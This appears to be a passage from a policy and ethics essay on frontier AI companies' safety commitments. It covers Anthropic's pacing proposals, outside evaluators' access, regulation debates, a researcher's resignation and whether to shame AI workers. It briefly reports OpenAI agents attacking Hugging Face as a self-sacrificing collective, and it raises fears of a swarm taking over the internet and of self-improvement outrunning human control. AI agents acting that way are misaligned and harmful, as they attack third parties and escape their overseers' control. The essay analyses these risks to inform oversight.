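None of these commitments is absolute. A company may oppose a law that would restrain only the careful developers, and it may withhold details that would help someone steal a model. The fourth can conflict with the second, because rivals may use a detailed account of what a model can do to decide what to try next.

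A developer with other reasons to build isn't fully bound by these commitments either. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely and would bring enormous benefits, so he could oppose a ban without contradicting himself. But he also thinks the industry is moving too fast for safety work to keep up. If competition is his only excuse for moving that fast, the commitments apply to his pace.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

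In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance too fast for people to control the results. Second, he was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

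Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise hinder them. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

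In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, his company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can benefit the leading company. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it isn't a reason to reject limits that someone else enforces.

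Amodei has since asked for such limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November proposals would let regulators block the training or internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release. Companies would have to assess the risk each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

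This would largely meet the first commitment if Anthropic lobbies for it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose criticism appears in Common Dreams, says the company has so far supported only one federal bill. The bill, an October draft, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock doesn't believe Anthropic's leaders backed it by mistake. He proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. This is a fair test because Amodei has promised to make such laws one of his top priorities.

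Other critics think the proposals would be too weak even if they passed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so companies might continue as before with official approval.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed limits, but Diario TI reports that these would rely on standards agreed between companies, with no specific role for government. A rival could ignore such standards, so they do less to remove the excuse that others will build superintelligence anyway. Elon Musk's whole response to the September essay was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse any particular policy.

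### What the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could help with the second commitment, because outsiders have little reason to believe a risk estimate that only the company can check. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work, and that the two companies already ran a business group together. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

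The access Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a better sign that the company meant what it promised. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Reuters had earlier reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have compromised.

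METR soon estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Diario TI reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from publication for commercial reasons. thezvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", though he thinks it is good that the companies are letting evaluators in.

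OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. By October it had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but if other staff believe Balesni and Korbak, they will be less willing to talk to evaluators, who will then learn less.

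Even evaluators with full access may not be able to tell how dangerous a model is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. Evaluators can more easily establish facts about the company, such as whether it has delayed a training run or ignored one of its own rules.

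Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models. thezvi says these reports, and OpenAI's, often contain things that are embarrassing for the companies and very alarming. Testing the "others will build it" argument would require more specific information, such as the company's own estimates of how likely a catastrophe is if it continues and if it stops. These estimates would be guesses, but a company that risks other people's lives based on them should be willing to share them with those people.

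### When to stop, and how fast to go

Anthropic has done least about the third commitment. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant took part. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. This is closer to a stated condition, but it doesn't cover the case where the company's own models become too dangerous and nobody else stops.

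Anthropic's recent restraint comes with few conditions that outsiders could hold the company to. Anthropic has said it will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but it alone will judge that progress. Diario TI describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments and says the essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds it proposes that regulators enforce.

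Anthropic's record on speeding up rivals is mixed. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The pause gives competitors less to copy. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and made its models harder to steal. But it will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

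If a new frontier model normally arrives every six months, a 14-day wait adds at most about 8% to the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds at most 33% to 49%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Neither wait would offset the doubling in speed that METR found.

On August 28, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. He could reasonably say that OpenAI shouldn't have to slow down first, but its rivals can say the same, and each new OpenAI model gives them another reason to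 hurry.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that staff at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He was therefore criticising Anthropic for relying on the argument that others will build superintelligence anyway.

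The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which is a more modest request than asking everyone to resign.

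Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing if his warning made Anthropic look powerful. He was therefore probably sincere, though he could still be wrong. His post had over 150 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) criticized such posts for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going seriously wrong. They are right, because few employees will give up large sums of money to warn strangers, and a company can learn to hire people who won't speak out.

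Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon said but kept their jobs. Hubinger, who gave his estimate of over 10% in reply to Coxon, added that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Those pressures explain why companies keep building, but they don't show that any particular person should help. Carlsmith addressed that question more fully when he joined Anthropic, saying he expected his own work there to do more good than harm.

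Lepora and Goodin's account implies that people like Hubinger and Marks can reduce their blame without resigning by speaking out, because they contribute less to the wrong if they also help outsiders restrain it. But once they have spoken publicly, they can't plead ignorance, so they need their work to do a lot of good.

In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan says they called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to stop building, and signing required a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

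The letter's main strength is its number of signatures. A company can replace one engineer but would struggle to replace several hundred at once, so the signatories as a group can't excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it. They could, for example, refuse to work on AI that builds its successors until their companies accept a limit on the speed of AI development. If they never use that power, the letter will have done little beyond making their views known to their employers.

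People outside the frontier companies face a smaller version of the same problem. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, the designer Matuschak (2023) asked whether he should make reading software that used language models. A utilitarian acquaintance told him he was "just not that important", because things were moving too fast for him to make any difference. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but young designers looked up to him, start-ups copied his work, and copycats attracted investment. He decided not to work on AI capabilities, not to share AI projects until he was confident they did enough good, and not to gush about exciting AI papers online. Choices like these let someone with little influence meet a limited responsibility without giving up the field.

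### Whether to shame people who work on AI

Some critics want much stronger pressure on individuals. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI down by making it shameful to work on, as campaigns have done to other industries. Holly Elmore applied the same idea to safety staff when she called Carlsmith a sellout. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies to Coxon's resignation, including Hubinger's, more shocking than the resignation.

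Supporters of stigmatizing AI researchers argue that if a neighbour were doing something with a 10% chance of killing your children, you wouldn't confine yourself to a civil discussion of his incentives. Critics who stay friendly with the researchers may therefore look as if they don't believe their own warnings. Supporters add that years of politeness haven't stopped the companies from growing. The companies pay enough to quiet many people's doubts, so critics need to counter the pay with social disapproval. They can still welcome back anyone who leaves and tells the public what they saw.

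Opponents reply that someone can do a terrible thing without being a terrible person. Critics who call a researcher evil, rather than calling her work wrong, give her a reason to stop listening and leave her less room to change her mind. The accusation is also hard to take back if the critics turn out to be mistaken about the risk. Comparisons with Nazis are especially likely to backfire because they are insulting and ignore differences in intent. The Nazis meant to murder people, whereas many alignment researchers took their jobs because they were afraid of what AI might do.

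Stigma may also drive out safety researchers at a higher rate than capabilities researchers. Suppose a company has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and the safety researchers care more about what critics think. If stigma persuades 18 capabilities researchers (2%) and 10 safety researchers (10%) to leave, the company will build slightly more slowly, with a tenth less safety work. People who think the safety work is useless would welcome that result, but not people who think it might save everyone. Both groups might approve if stigma mostly deterred new capabilities researchers from applying.

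If critics condemn only those who admit the danger, researchers will also learn to keep their estimates of it to themselves. Hubinger attracted anger because he gave his estimate in public, while a colleague with the same estimate who said nothing attracted none. Critics can reduce this problem by stigmatizing particular kinds of work, such as training more powerful models, whether or not the people doing it say they are afraid.
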